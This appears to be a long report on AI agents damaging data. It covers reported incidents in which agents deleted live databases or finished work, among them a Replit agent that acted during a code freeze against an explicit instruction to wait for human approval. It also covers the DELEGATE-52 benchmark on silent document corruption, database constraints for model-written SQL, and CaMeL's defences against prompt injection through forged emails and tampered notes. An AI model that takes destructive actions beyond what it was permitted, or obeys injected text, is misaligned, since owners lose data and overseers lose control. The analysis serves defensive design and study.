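Infrastructure matters more than the model for preventing the next deletion, although the agent's action was the immediate cause and a better model would make such requests less often. Railway made deletions recoverable for all its customers with one change to its API, and nobody can make a comparable repair to a model. The API change works equally well if the request comes from a tired employee or someone who has stolen a token.

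Railway overstates the safety of its newer products. Abdelwahab writes that agents can't "go rogue" when they use its MCP server, a connection that gives them a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. This limits agents to those tools, but they can still misuse them. Railway's Guardrails feature had only two policies at the time, both about exposing services to the public internet, and neither would have prevented a deletion.

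### Replit and two later deletions

Similar deletions made the news before and after PocketOS. These reports can't show how often agents destroy data, because the press rarely covers agents that finish their tasks without incident.

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a company that sells AI programming tools, deleted a live company database during an experiment by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, and that the agent had been explicitly told not to proceed without human approval. As at PocketOS, the instructions were only text, and the agent had the access it needed to delete live data. The agent also wrote in a confession that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. Crane's agent did not give an emotional explanation, but both agents' statements are equally weak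 evidence of why they acted.

A case from July 2026 involved a newer model, Claude Opus 5. A developer described it on Reddit, and *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells it for a Russian security site. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure by itself. The agent already had a credential, so it didn't have to find one as the agent at PocketOS did.

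The agent ran a command whose name suggests that it only compares two versions of a database's structure. The command first empties a disposable "shadow" database, and the agent gave it the live database to use as the shadow. It wiped all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from outdated files, so two tables that weren't in those files disappeared entirely. A filter that looked for words like "delete" or "drop" in the agent's commands would probably have missed this. A read-only database account would have prevented it. Much of the data, but not all, was recovered from backups and other sources.

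Before the developer noticed anything, the agent reported that the database was destroyed and accepted blame. Such a message is useful as an alarm because a person can check right away whether the tables are empty, but it is weak evidence of why the model chose that command.

In October 2026 the Swedish edition of the television competition *The Challenge* lost its finished edit weeks before release. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The backup system had also failed, so the producers have to recut the whole season from the raw footage, which survived.

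In all four cases the agent reportedly had enough access to destroy live data or finished work. In the three from 2026, the owners also lacked a complete, recent backup they could restore themselves. TV4, the channel that commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead of AI. That may be fair, but if Aftonbladet's sources are right, one human mistake was letting an agent delete a finished season.

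## Silent damage to documents: the DELEGATE-52 experiment

A language model can damage a file that still opens normally and looks complete, which is harder to notice than an agent deleting a company's bookings. In April 2026, three Microsoft researchers published an experiment that measures this kind of damage (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*). They gave models long series of edits to make on real work documents. By the end, even the three best models had damaged about a quarter of the content on average. The researchers call their test DELEGATE-52, after the 52 professional domains it covers.

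### An edit and its inverse

Researchers normally need a correct version of an edited document to grade the edit against, and preparing these for thousands of edits would take a lot of expert labour. Laban and colleagues avoid this by pairing every edit with a second one that undoes it. A model that carries out both perfectly returns the original document, so they can compare the result with the original and count any difference in content as damage.

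One of the documents is an accounting ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit. The model must split the ledger into separate files by expense category, then merge those files back into one ledger in date order. Each step runs in a fresh session, so the model can't look back at the original when it merges. Suppose the ledger contains a hotel bill for $412. If the merged ledger lists the bill as $421 or omits it, the model made a mistake in one of the two steps, but the test can't show which.

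The ledger has ten of these pairs. Other pairs convert the amounts to euros or sort the expenses by the person reimbursed. Some edits, such as reordering a document, would normally destroy information, so the researchers have the model record the original order in an extra file.

The whole benchmark has 310 work environments. Each contains a document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, its edit pairs, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractor documents. Distractors are files on a related topic that the task doesn't require, such as Hack Club's reimbursement policy. The benchmark includes them because people rarely give a model only the files it needs.

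### The reconstruction score

For each of the 52 domains, the researchers wrote a *domain parser*, a program that turns one kind of document into structured data. From a recipe, for example, the parser extracts the ingredients with their quantities, the steps and the tips. Other code then compares two parsed documents and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't. Comparing documents character by character would be misleading, because a new date format in a ledger would count as heavy damage, while a wrong digit in a payment would hardly count.

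One interaction is one instruction carried out, so a round trip takes two. The reconstruction score after *k* interactions compares the original document *s* with ŝ, the version that exists after *k*/2 round trips:

RS@*k*(*s*) = sim(*s*, ŝ at round trip *k*/2)

The main experiment chains ten round trips, or 20 interactions. Each round trip starts from the document the previous one produced, so damage can build up. The results are usually given as percentages, but they depend on how much weight the comparison gives each fault (in recipes, 40% each for ingredients and steps and 20% for tips), so a score of 75 doesn't mean that exactly a quarter of the entries are wrong.

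### Scores after 20 interactions

All 19 models damaged the documents, and their average score at the end was about 50. The table shows six of the models. A "large failure" is a single round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Chains with a large failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
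| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The widely quoted figure of 25% comes from the first three rows and describes how much of the score is lost after a long chain. IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows* instead reports it as models having "corrupted data about one-quarter of the time", which would mean that one edit in four goes wrong.

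Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a domain if it still scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Python is the only domain for which most models are ready, with 17 of the 19 reaching this score. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro is ready in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models did better on repetitive, highly structured documents than on ordinary prose, which fits earlier findings that they do best where software can check their answers during training. A company that trusts a model with code therefore has little reason to assume that the same model is safe with its contracts.

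### What made the damage worse

Longer documents were damaged more. The researchers tested GPT-5.4 on five kinds of document, including ledgers, at lengths from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. After two interactions, the shortest documents scored 97.3 and the longest 90.1. After 20 interactions, the shortest scored 91.4 and the longest 59.9.

Distractor documents also did harm that was hard to see at first. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points after the first round trip, but by 6.3 points at the end. In longer chains of 100 interactions, the losses slowed but did not stop, and GPT-5.4 ended with a score of 58.7.

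The variety of edits also mattered. When GPT-5.4 repeated the same edit and its inverse ten times, it finished with a score of 87.1, compared with 66.9 for a mixture of edits on the same documents. An assistant that repeats one narrow job might therefore do less damage than the main results suggest.

Laban and colleagues also tested four GPT models with tools that let them read, write and delete files and run Python code. Their final scores were about 6 points lower on average than without tools, and GPT-5.4's fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The models often wrote out whole files, although a search-and-replace command would have left the rest of the file untouched. GPT-5.4 used code for 45% of its edits, and GPT-4.1 for only 10%. Tool use also made the models process two to five times as much input. An IBM engineer quoted in IBM's *LLMs corrupt the documents they work on* says that many models start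 to struggle at around 10,000 tokens.

The tools were basic, and nobody had tuned them for the task. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* warns against treating them as representative of production systems. The result shows that file system access alone doesn't prevent damage. A tool that lets the model change one named field, while ordinary code copies everything else, could do much better, but the experiment didn't test one.

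### Rare failures that do most of the harm

In individual chains, a model often returns a document almost perfectly several times and then loses 10 to 30 points or more in one round trip. These large failures account for at least 80% of the total damage for every model, so the averages fall mainly because of them rather than because of a small loss with each edit. The stronger models mostly have fewer large failures, and have them later.

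Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score of 80.9 is a poor guide to what happens in a single chain of edits. In 62% of chains, the model had no large failure. In the other 38%, large failures lowered the score by about 50 points per chain, a figure calculated by dividing the reported average loss by the share of chains with a large failure. Someone who uses the model for 20 edits is therefore more likely than not to avoid a large failure, but could lose half the document's score if one occurs.

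This pattern is hard for human reviewers to catch. In a blog post, *The Hidden Corruption Tax of AI Delegation*, the engineer Danjou argues that people are bad at spotting rare errors among normal-looking output. He offers no data of his own, but the worry is reasonable (a later section covers the evidence from clinical notes). He recommends the automatic checks that programmers already use, including linters, which are programs that look for suspicious patterns in code. A linter would help with a malformed ledger, but it would not flag a well-formed payment of $421, even if the amount was wrong.

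### From missing entries to wrong ones

Laban and colleagues divided damage into deletion, where content is missing, and corruption, where content is present but incorrect. To separate the two, they counted the elements in each document, such as ledger entries, before and after the edits. If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 95, they attribute 5 points of damage to deletion. If that ledger's score is 80, the total damage is 20 points, and they attribute the other 15 to corruption.

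Deletion accounted for 70–73% of the damage done by the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% of the damage done by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Better models thus leave documents that look more complete, and their mistakes are harder to notice.

The size of this shift depends on the method. If a model drops five entries and invents five others, the count is unchanged and the whole loss is classified as corruption. The researchers also labelled individual failures by type, and deletion then made up 28% of failures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT-4o, a much smaller gap. Corruption is the larger problem for the strongest models under both methods.

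### How far the results apply to real work

Round trips, such as splitting a ledger and merging it again, are a way to measure damage, not something people normally do at work. They leave out many ordinary tasks, such as improving the style of a report, because those have no exact inverse. They can also inflate a model's score, because a model that does only part of the first edit has less to undo. A GPT-5.4 judge classified about one step in six as partly done, so the scores may slightly overstate what the models can do.

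The sessions are also artificial, because each instruction is complete and the model gets one attempt, with no user to point out a figure that looks wrong. Laban and colleagues expect more damage in realistic conversations, because models do worse when users reveal what they want bit by bit. But there could be less damage if the user checks the work. In the experiment, a bad edit always becomes the starting point for the next one, while a careful company would reject it and go back to the previous version. Microsoft also says that verification loops can reduce the damage in production systems, though there are no measurements of the reduction in its statement.

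The experiment is also a poor match for the supplier assistant, which changes one field at a time. The results are more relevant if the company asks a model to rewrite the whole supplier list, or lets it reorganise a contract every few weeks.

The models in the test date from March 2026 or earlier. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication, or scores for models released since. The best GPT score rose from 14.7 to 71.5 between models released 16 months apart, so newer models probably do better, but how much better is unknown.

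In a related experiment, *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) passed messages along chains of models told to re-encode them faithfully. The strong models showed no cumulative loss, while the weak ones lost a lot. Gradual decay is therefore not inevitable, at least when the task is only to pass information on. But when the researchers planted an error in a chain of weak models, it was still there three steps later in 83–100% of cases, so a company shouldn't expect later edits to repair earlier damage.

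### Counting, piloting and asking another model

A common way to check an edited document is to count something, such as its words. An AI manager quoted by IT Brew suggests word counts for documents that shouldn't change. This check is easy and catches a missing page, but it would miss most of the damage from the stronger models, because replacing a right amount with a wrong one doesn't change the word count.

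A short pilot is also weak evidence. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after the first round trip, at 91.5 and 91.1, but finished almost 16 points apart. Nor does it help to assume that the first loss will repeat at the same rate. That would predict final scores of about 41 for GPT-5 and 39 for Kimi K2.5, when the real ones were 48.3 and 64.1. A pilot should therefore run for as many edits as the company expects to make between checks, on documents of realistic length. (A later section covers the sampling of writes once a system is live.)

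The third shortcut is to ask a language model whether two documents have the same content. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate this from 0 to 100 and compared its ratings with the domain parsers' scores using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put all the documents in the same order. For pairs of similar length, the correlation was 0.474. Squaring it shows that one ranking explains about 22% of the variation in the other, which the researchers round up to "at most 25%". Over the full sample the correlation was 0.634, or about 40% of the variation, but that sample includes truncated documents, which are easy to detect with any method. The model ratings tended to be too high, because a document with one serious error still looks much like the original.

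The parser scores are the standard of truth here, but parsers also make mistakes, so some of the disagreement may not come from errors by the judge. Other evidence is more favorable to model judges. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) tested for silent loss when software converts messages from one model provider's format to another's. A small judge model found 108 of 125 planted faults and wrongly flagged 6 of 100 harmless changes. In a second arrangement with the same pairs, it found only 72 of the faults. A rule-based check caught 1,595 of 2,129 faults, about 75%, with no false alarms in 335 harmless changes. The samples differ, so these figures don't show which method is better.

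They do suggest using a judge as an extra detector that can send a document to a person but can't approve it alone, especially if the document contains text from outsiders.

### Comparing the ledger before and after

A company can use the experiment's parser without any round trips. The company keeps the old version of the ledger, lets the model edit a copy, parses both and lists the differences. The table shows how this *before-and-after comparison* would deal with some possible faults if the task were to split the ledger by category.

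| Fault after the edit | Number of entries | Total of all amounts | Before-and-after comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payment is missing | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| $412 has become $421 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Two payments have swapped amounts | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| An invented payment has replaced a real one for the same sum | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| A hotel bill is in the file for meals | Missed | Missed | Caught |
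| The original ledger had the wrong amount | Missed | Missed | Missed |

When a model splits a ledger by category, every old entry must appear exactly once in the new files, in the file for its category and with the same date, payee and amount, and the files must contain nothing else. Ordinary code can enforce this deterministically. A change of content needs a narrower rule. If the instruction is to move taxi fares from "office" to "travel", only the category may change, and only on taxi entries. Code can reject any other change and show the permitted changes to an employee, who then reads five lines instead of the whole ledger.

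The comparison should run after every edit, before the new version replaces the old one. Most of the harm in DELEGATE-52 came from single steps that went badly wrong, and rejecting such a step keeps its errors out of later ones. The decision to accept or reject an edit should rest on the list of differences instead of an overall score. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), a benchmark for edits to Office files, gives each task a score and a strict pass or fail. Codex, one of the three systems tested, scored 90 out of 100 on each of the first four easy tasks but failed all of them.

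Checking only that the new file is well formed is much weaker. *TeXFix-Bench* (2026) gave seven models documents with broken source code that software could no longer turn into finished pages. Among the repairs that made the documents usable again, 13.6–18.5% had materially altered the text. A model can likewise alter the contents of a ledger that the accounting program still opens without an error. A database can enforce stricter rules, as the next section describes, but many documents have only the rules of their file format.

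Writing a parser takes time, though many standard formats already have one, and the researchers used existing libraries where they could. A parser also extracts only what its author thought to include. If it ignores the comments in a ledger, the model can delete a comment saying that a payment is in dispute, and the comparison won't detect the deletion.

The comparison is also poor at detecting changes that the model should have made but didn't. *EditPropBench* (2026) changed a fact in a scientific manuscript and tested whether models updated the statements that depended on it. The best of five systems missed about 30% of the hard cases, where the dependence was implicit or loosely worded. Suppose an employee asks the model to correct an invoice in the ledger from $1,200 to $12,000. The model changes only that amount, so the comparison shows exactly the change requested. Code can recompute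 the quarterly total, but a reader has to notice that the note underneath still describes the quarter as within budget.

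## Rules enforced by the database: an experiment with model-written SQL

A ledger kept as a file has few built-in rules, so somebody has to write a program that compares the old version with the new one. A relational database can store rules with the data and check every write against them. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, an October 2026 paper by Hasara Kalumin and Amol Deshpande of the University of Maryland, examines what happens when the database lacks such rules and a language model has to supply them. It also proposes a way for databases to enforce more rules than they do now.

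### From one row to several tables

The simplest integrity constraints concern a single row. *Constraints*, a section of the manual for the open-source database PostgreSQL, gives the example of a product table that accepts only prices above zero. The designer writes this rule as a CHECK constraint, and any statement that breaks it then produces an error. But a missing price passes the check, because comparing an unknown value with zero gives neither true nor false, so designers usually add a not-null constraint, which rejects a row with no price.

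Some constraints compare rows. A unique constraint stops two suppliers from having the same supplier number. A foreign key requires a value to exist in another table, so nobody can record an order for a product that the product table doesn't contain. An exclusion constraint can prevent overlaps, such as two bookings of one rental car for the same day. The database can check these rules quickly because it keeps an index, a lookup structure that finds the relevant rows without searching the whole table.

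A rule such as "an instructor advises at most five students" is harder to enforce, because no single row breaks it. PostgreSQL tests a CHECK constraint only against the row being inserted or updated, so the constraint can't count other rows. Oracle's *Maintaining Data Integrity in Database Applications* gives the example of a rule that every department must have at least one employee. Deleting a department's last employee breaks that rule without changing the department's own row.

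The way designers divide data into tables creates more rules of this kind. In Kalumin and Deshpande's example, a university keeps students, instructors and other people in three tables. No two people may share an email address, but a unique constraint covers only one table, so it would not stop a student and an instructor from having the same address.

### Why the wider rules moved into applications

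The SQL standard has included a command for such rules, CREATE ASSERTION, since 1992. Oracle's *CREATE ASSERTION* defines an assertion as a true-or-false expression that the database must keep true while people change the data. To Kalumin and Deshpande's knowledge, Oracle is the only major database that supports the command, and its support has significant limitations. According to *The Doctor's On-Call Shift solved with SQL Assertions*, Oracle rejects assertions that use functions such as COUNT, and using COUNT is the obvious way to write the five-student rule.

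Databases lack this support mainly because enforcing arbitrary rules would take so much work. The database might have to search several tables after every small change, and it would also have to coordinate people making changes at the same moment. Magueta, in *CREATE ASSERTION*, raised the idea on the PostgreSQL developers' mailing list. Tom Lane replied that everyone who had looked at it had "run away screaming", citing performance, complexity and deadlocks, in which two operations wait for each other forever. He added that, under the standard, someone with read-only permission on a table could apparently block all updates to it by creating an assertion that the updates would violate.

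Programmers therefore put the wider rules into applications. The university's enrolment program would count an instructor's students before adding another. This worked reasonably well as long as people who knew the rules wrote and reviewed the code, and every write went through that code. A model that sends its own SQL to the database bypasses the enrolment program and its check.

### Sixty attempts without the rules and sixty with them

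Kalumin and Deshpande chose six rules that the university database's table descriptions didn't contain. Two required IDs and emails to be unique across the three tables of people, and two required IDs and names to be unique across three tables of course content. The fifth limited each instructor to five students. The sixth required everyone with the same role to have the same access profile.

For each of the six rules, a prompt described one specific insertion or update and asked for the SQL. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra each made five attempts per rule, for a total of 60 trials. A second round repeated the 60 trials with all six rules written in the prompt.

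Without the rules, none of the 60 responses contained a check. Each was a bare command to insert or update a row, and would have broken the rule if anyone had run it. The test's design partly explains this result, since nobody could guess a limit of five students from a list of columns. The missing checks on IDs are more surprising because unique IDs are common, although the table descriptions didn't declare the IDs unique either. The trials are best read as measuring what happens to a rule that exists only in an application the model bypasses.

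With the rules in the prompt, the responses varied much more:

| Response | Trials | Result if the write would break the rule and nobody else is writing |
|---|---|---|
| A condition inside the write | 40 | Nothing changes, and no error appears |
| A check that raises an error | 15 | The write stops with an error |
| No check | 4 | The write goes through |
| Empty response | 1 | There is nothing to run |

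Stating the rules clearly helped, and 55 of the 60 responses now contained a check. But the most common kind of check raises no error when it blocks a change. If the instructor already has five students, the database reports that the command succeeded and changed zero rows. An agent that doesn't look at the number of rows may wrongly tell the registrar that the student has an advisor. Several responses mentioned the danger, but their code did nothing about it.

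The code also became harder to review. Its average length rose from 16 words to 153 for the rule on people's IDs. Some responses contained, without any warning, unfilled placeholders that could have put meaningless values into the database.

Kalumin and Deshpande classified the SQL by reading it. They didn't run it with several users at once, so their counts measure faults in the code, not damage to data. The sixty trials are also a small sample, because they consist of ten attempts at each of six requests, all for the same database. A larger study could easily change the split between 40 and 15. The case for enforcement in the database depends more on the four unguarded responses than on that split, because a single unguarded write can break a rule that every other program follows.

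### Two transactions and a sixth student

Even the responses that raise an error can let a sixth student through. The problem arises when two *transactions* overlap. A transaction is a group of statements that the database commits or cancels as a whole. Suppose an instructor has four students, and two agents each try to add one:

| Step | Transaction A | Transaction B | Students in the committed data |
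|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts 4 students | | 4 |
| 2 | | Counts 4 students | 4 |
| 3 | Assigns Ana | | 4 |
| 4 | | Assigns Ben | 4 |
| 5 | Commits | | 5 |
| 6 | | Commits | 6 |

Both checks ran correctly, and both found room for one more student. PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation* explains that in the default mode, Read Committed, a query returns only data that other transactions committed before the query began. Transaction B would have counted four even if it had run its check after step 3, because A had assigned Ana but not yet committed. The two transactions also changed different rows, Ana's and Ben's, so the database did not make either one wait for the other.

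Database researchers call this *write skew*. Putting the count and the write in one statement narrows the gap between them but doesn't close it, so the 40 responses with a condition inside the write have the same weakness. A stricter mode called Repeatable Read gives each transaction a stable view of the data, but both views can still contain four students.

*TOKI* (2026), a paper on stored memory for agents, tested PostgreSQL for write skew by running two competing writers 30 times in each mode. Write skew occurred in every run under Read Committed and Repeatable Read, and in none under Serializable, the strictest mode. The runs were designed to make the writers collide, so they don't show how often write skew happens in practice. Two agents will rarely assign students to the same instructor in the same fraction of a second, but the period in which they can conflict can last much longer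 if an agent leaves its transaction open while the model produces more text.

Serializable mode guarantees that committed transactions have the same effect as running them one at a time in some order. Whichever of A and B ran first, the other would count five students, so they cannot both count four and commit. PostgreSQL tracks which transactions read data that others are changing, and it cancels one of the two with an error. The program must then retry that transaction from the beginning. On the second attempt it counts five students, and its own check stops the write.

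PostgreSQL's *Data Consistency Checks at the Application Level* adds that every write, and every read that needs a consistent view, has to use Serializable mode. Only one of the 60 responses used this mode with retries. Rather than leave the choice to a model, an administrator can make Serializable mode the default and have the database reject transactions in weaker modes. However, this mode doesn't add a missing check. A command that assigns a sixth student without checking the limit will still succeed, because it would succeed even if nobody else were writing.

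Some responses used locks, which make other transactions wait. Locking a whole table works but holds up everyone else writing to it, and one response locked seven of the eight tables to insert one row. Other responses locked only the instructor's row, which protects the limit only if every other program locks that row too. In another trial of the same task, a model produced a plain update without any lock. Code from another session can therefore break the rule even when a model has written correct code.

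Designers can enforce the limit in the database today with one row per instructor that stores the number of students, and a CHECK constraint that rejects any number above five. A trigger, which is code the database runs automatically, updates this number with every assignment. Transactions A and B now both have to change the same row. In Read Committed mode, B waits until A has committed, tries to raise the number from five to six, and fails. This works even if the SQL that started the assignment contained no check. However, the designer has to make the trigger cover every way of adding, moving or removing a student, and write another trigger for the next rule.

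### Trying a rule before enforcing it

Kalumin and Deshpande want to give this work to a *constraint governor*, a component that keeps a list of all the rules and decides how to enforce each one. So far it is only a design. People could declare rules, or software could suggest them after analysing application code, past queries or the data. The governor would choose whether to test a rule after each statement, at commit or later, and whether a violation cancels the write, quarantines the data or only raises an alert.

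A suggested rule may be wrong, so the governor could first enforce it *provisionally*, raising alerts while letting the writes through. Suppose each supplier in the supplier table seems to have exactly one bank account. A month of alerts might reveal that some suppliers have a second account for payments in dollars. The company could then drop or change the rule before it blocked any legitimate payment. If all the writes that raised alerts turned out to be mistakes, the governor could start blocking writes that break the rule.

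A trial period gives no protection while it lasts, and its results can mislead. A rule that raises no alerts may be sound, or the situation where it would fail may not have come up. Many alerts can mean that the rule is wrong or that the assistant keeps making the same mistake, so a person has to look at the individual cases. Kalumin and Deshpande leave open how to judge this evidence and what to do about data that already breaks a new rule.

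They also want a rejection to name the broken rule and the values that conflict, so that a model can correct its proposal. A reply such as "this instructor already has five students" is far more useful to an agent than a report of zero changed rows. In systems where no single point controls all writes, the governor would watch a copy of the changes instead. It could then raise an alert, quarantine the data, keep it from reaching later users or start a repair, but it couldn't necessarily cancel the original write. (A later section describes a platform that checks changes on a separate copy before release.)

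### What enforcement costs

Kalumin and Deshpande have built only the *constraint indexes*, as an extension to PostgreSQL. These work like a unique constraint that covers several tables. For the email rule, the extension keeps a compact list of everyone's ID and email in memory. Before a transaction adds a person to any of the three tables, it must reserve and lock the ID and email in this list. A second transaction with the same email has to wait, and fails if the first one commits. If the first transaction is cancelled, the extension removes its reservation. After a restart, the extension rebuilds the list from the tables.

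The test database held about 5.7 million entities. The table shows its throughput in thousands of transactions per second with 256 simultaneous clients. The third column shows results for the faster of two existing methods that maintain extra tables and stay correct when transactions overlap.

| Operation and rule | No enforcement | Existing method | Constraint index | Speed kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
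| Add a person (unique ID and email) | 87.7 | 57.8 | 79.6 | 90.9% |
| Change a student's advisor (limit of five) | 49.2 | 25.2 | 38.7 | 78.6% |
| Add an identity card (unique number) | 40.5 | 29.6 | 32.9 | 81.4% |
| Link a person to course content (limits on both) | 91.9 | 36.6 | 88.1 | 95.9% |

The five-student rule reduces speed by about a fifth, the largest loss in any test where constraint indexes enforced all the rules. Most organisations could probably accept that, since few student offices need 38,000 changes of advisor per second. Triggers that count the rows were almost as fast on this task, at 37,600 changes per second, but they ran in Read Committed mode and so could allow a sixth student. Kalumin and Deshpande didn't measure the same checks in Serializable mode with retries, which would have been a useful comparison because anyone with PostgreSQL can already use that mode.

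A bigger limitation is that the extension doesn't intercept ordinary SQL. It relies on every program calling its functions before writing, so it misses commands that a model sends directly to the database, which are the writes that motivated the paper. An administrator could close this gap by letting the model's database account change the tables only through approved functions. Kalumin and Deshpande also wrote the code for each tested rule by hand and leave generating it automatically to future work.

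### One adjudicator for all proposals

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a different design, called Agentic Redux, in which agents cannot write data themselves. They submit proposals to a single "meta-agent", which is ordinary code rather than a language model and applies a fixed checklist of rules. It works out what the data would look like after the change, tests every rule on the result and commits the change only if they all hold. Otherwise it rejects the proposal or passes it to a person. A log that nobody can edit afterwards records each decision and the reason for any refusal.

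In Sterling's example, two agents share a budget of $100,000. One wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each purchase is within the budget, but together they come to $105,000. The adjudicator handles one proposal at a time, so by the time it considers the second purchase, the first has already reduced the budget.

Sterling developed the design for a billing problem in Arizona's public health programme, AHCCCS. The programme allows three detailed drug tests in 90 days for a patient who has been abstinent for over 90 days. In one example, such a patient has a detailed test on 23 March and fails a simpler test on 26 March, and the clinic orders another detailed test the same day. The failed test has moved the patient to a tier that allows only one detailed test every seven days, so the programme won't pay for the new one. A billing agent with the old record would still count it as covered,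 but an adjudicator with both the laboratory's and the billing team's data can catch the error.

Sterling gives a mathematical proof that, if the data obeys the rules at the start, it will obey them after any sequence of proposals, even if prompt injection produced some of them. This is a much stronger claim than any test result could support. But the proof covers a model of the system and not every bug in the real software, so Sterling recommends additional safeguards. A language model wrote about 90% of the formal appendix. Sterling checked it and found errors in earlier versions, so an independent review would be worthwhile. The person who receives escalated cases can also approve a change that breaks the rules.

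With both the adjudicator and the governor, agents may propose anything, but ordinary code determines what takes effect. Kalumin and Deshpande accept that a layer in front of the database could enforce the rules if every write had to pass through it. The database is the safer place to enforce them if several programs already have direct access, because an adjudicator can't stop an agent that finds a working database password, much as the agent at PocketOS found a token. An adjudicator is better when the shared resources include things outside the database.

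In a programming example from *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), one agent finds that nothing uses a definition and deletes it, while another agent adds code that depends on it. No database constraint covers a folder of program files. Running the agents one after another would prevent the conflict, but *CoAgent* (2026) notes that agents may run for hours or days, while classical database methods rely on transactions finishing quickly. Cancelling an agent's work after six hours wastes far more work than retrying a short SQL statement. *Tracking State Footprints* suggests letting the agents repair the conflict and accepting the repair only if the result satisfies the rules. In Sterling's design, agents submit short proposals at the end of their work, which reduces the time between the check and the commit, but the adjudicator may still reject a plan that took hours to prepare.

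### A well-formed false account number

All these methods accept a false value if it is well formed, which is how the invented Porsche got into the expense table. If a forged email leads the supplier assistant to enter a thief's bank account number, the number passes the format and check-digit tests because it belongs to a real account at a real bank. For the same reason, it even satisfies a foreign key that requires the bank to be on a list of known banks.

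If the assistant had swapped two digits of the correct number, the check digits would probably have caught the error. The same constraints therefore protect well against this kind of mistake but offer almost no protection against fraud. A unique constraint on account numbers might help if the thief used one account for several suppliers, but it could also block honest suppliers that have their customers pay the same finance company.

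To guard against fraud, the company could create a table of confirmed accounts, in which an employee records the supplier and the account number after a phone call. A foreign key on both fields together would then reject any account in the supplier table that hasn't been confirmed for that supplier. Neither field may be null, because PostgreSQL by default skips the foreign-key check if either one is. The assistant's database account must not be able to write to the table of confirmed accounts, or a manipulated assistant could add the confirmation itself.

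The database then guarantees that someone with the right permission recorded a confirmation, but not that the employee rang the right number. Sterling likewise says that Agentic Redux doesn't guarantee that outside facts are recorded faithfully. Rules about where data may flow, which the next section covers, can restrict which sources may supply an account number, but they can't establish whether the number from a permitted source is correct.

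## Designs that limit what a manipulated model can write: CaMeL and the agent design patterns

A database constraint can check the format of an account number, but not whether the number came from an employee or from a stranger's email. CaMeL (short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning") is a design that tracks where data comes from and uses ordinary code to enforce rules based on its source. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Like David C, they assume that text can manipulate a model, so they restrict what a manipulated model can do.

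### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on the *dual LLM pattern*, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model receives only the user's request and chooses which tools to use. Untrusted text goes to a separate "quarantined" model, which has no tools. That model's answers go into named variables, which the planning model can use without receiving their contents.

This arrangement has a flaw, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Someone who has tampered with the notes can get the quarantined model to return a different address. The assistant then sends the document to someone other than Bob, even though it follows the correct plan.

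CaMeL deals with this in five steps:

1. The planning model turns the user's request into a program, written in a restricted version of the language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives that text to the quarantined model, which returns a value in a set format, such as an email address.
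4. The interpreter attaches tags called *capabilities* to every value. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, these record the value's sources and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the call and its tags and allows or denies it.

### A supplier's email under CaMeL

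Suppose an employee tells the supplier assistant to update the bank account of a supplier called Nordvik from its latest email. The planning model might write this program:

```
email = get_latest_email("Nordvik")
account = quarantined_model("Find the new account number",
                            email, output_type=AccountNumber)
update_supplier("Nordvik", "bank_account", account)
```

The program fixes the supplier, the field and the number of updates before any model reads the email. If the email is from a thief and contains an order to replace every supplier's account number, it may fool the quarantined model completely. But that model has no tools and can return only one account number, and the program still updates only Nordvik.

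That account number may be the thief's. The interpreter tags the email as untrusted, and the number inherits the tag. The company could write a policy that allows a contact name from an email but a bank account only from the table of confirmed accounts. The interpreter would then refuse the update or ask an employee to approve it. Without such a policy, the interpreter would write the thief's number to the supplier table.

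The supplier assistant may process its mailbox under a standing instruction, without an employee request for each email. The planning model then has to write a program before the next email's topic is known, so the program needs one branch for phone numbers and another for bank accounts. The email determines which branch runs, which security researchers call *branch steering*. The plan alone therefore can't stop a hostile email from triggering the bank-account branch, so that branch needs its own policy.

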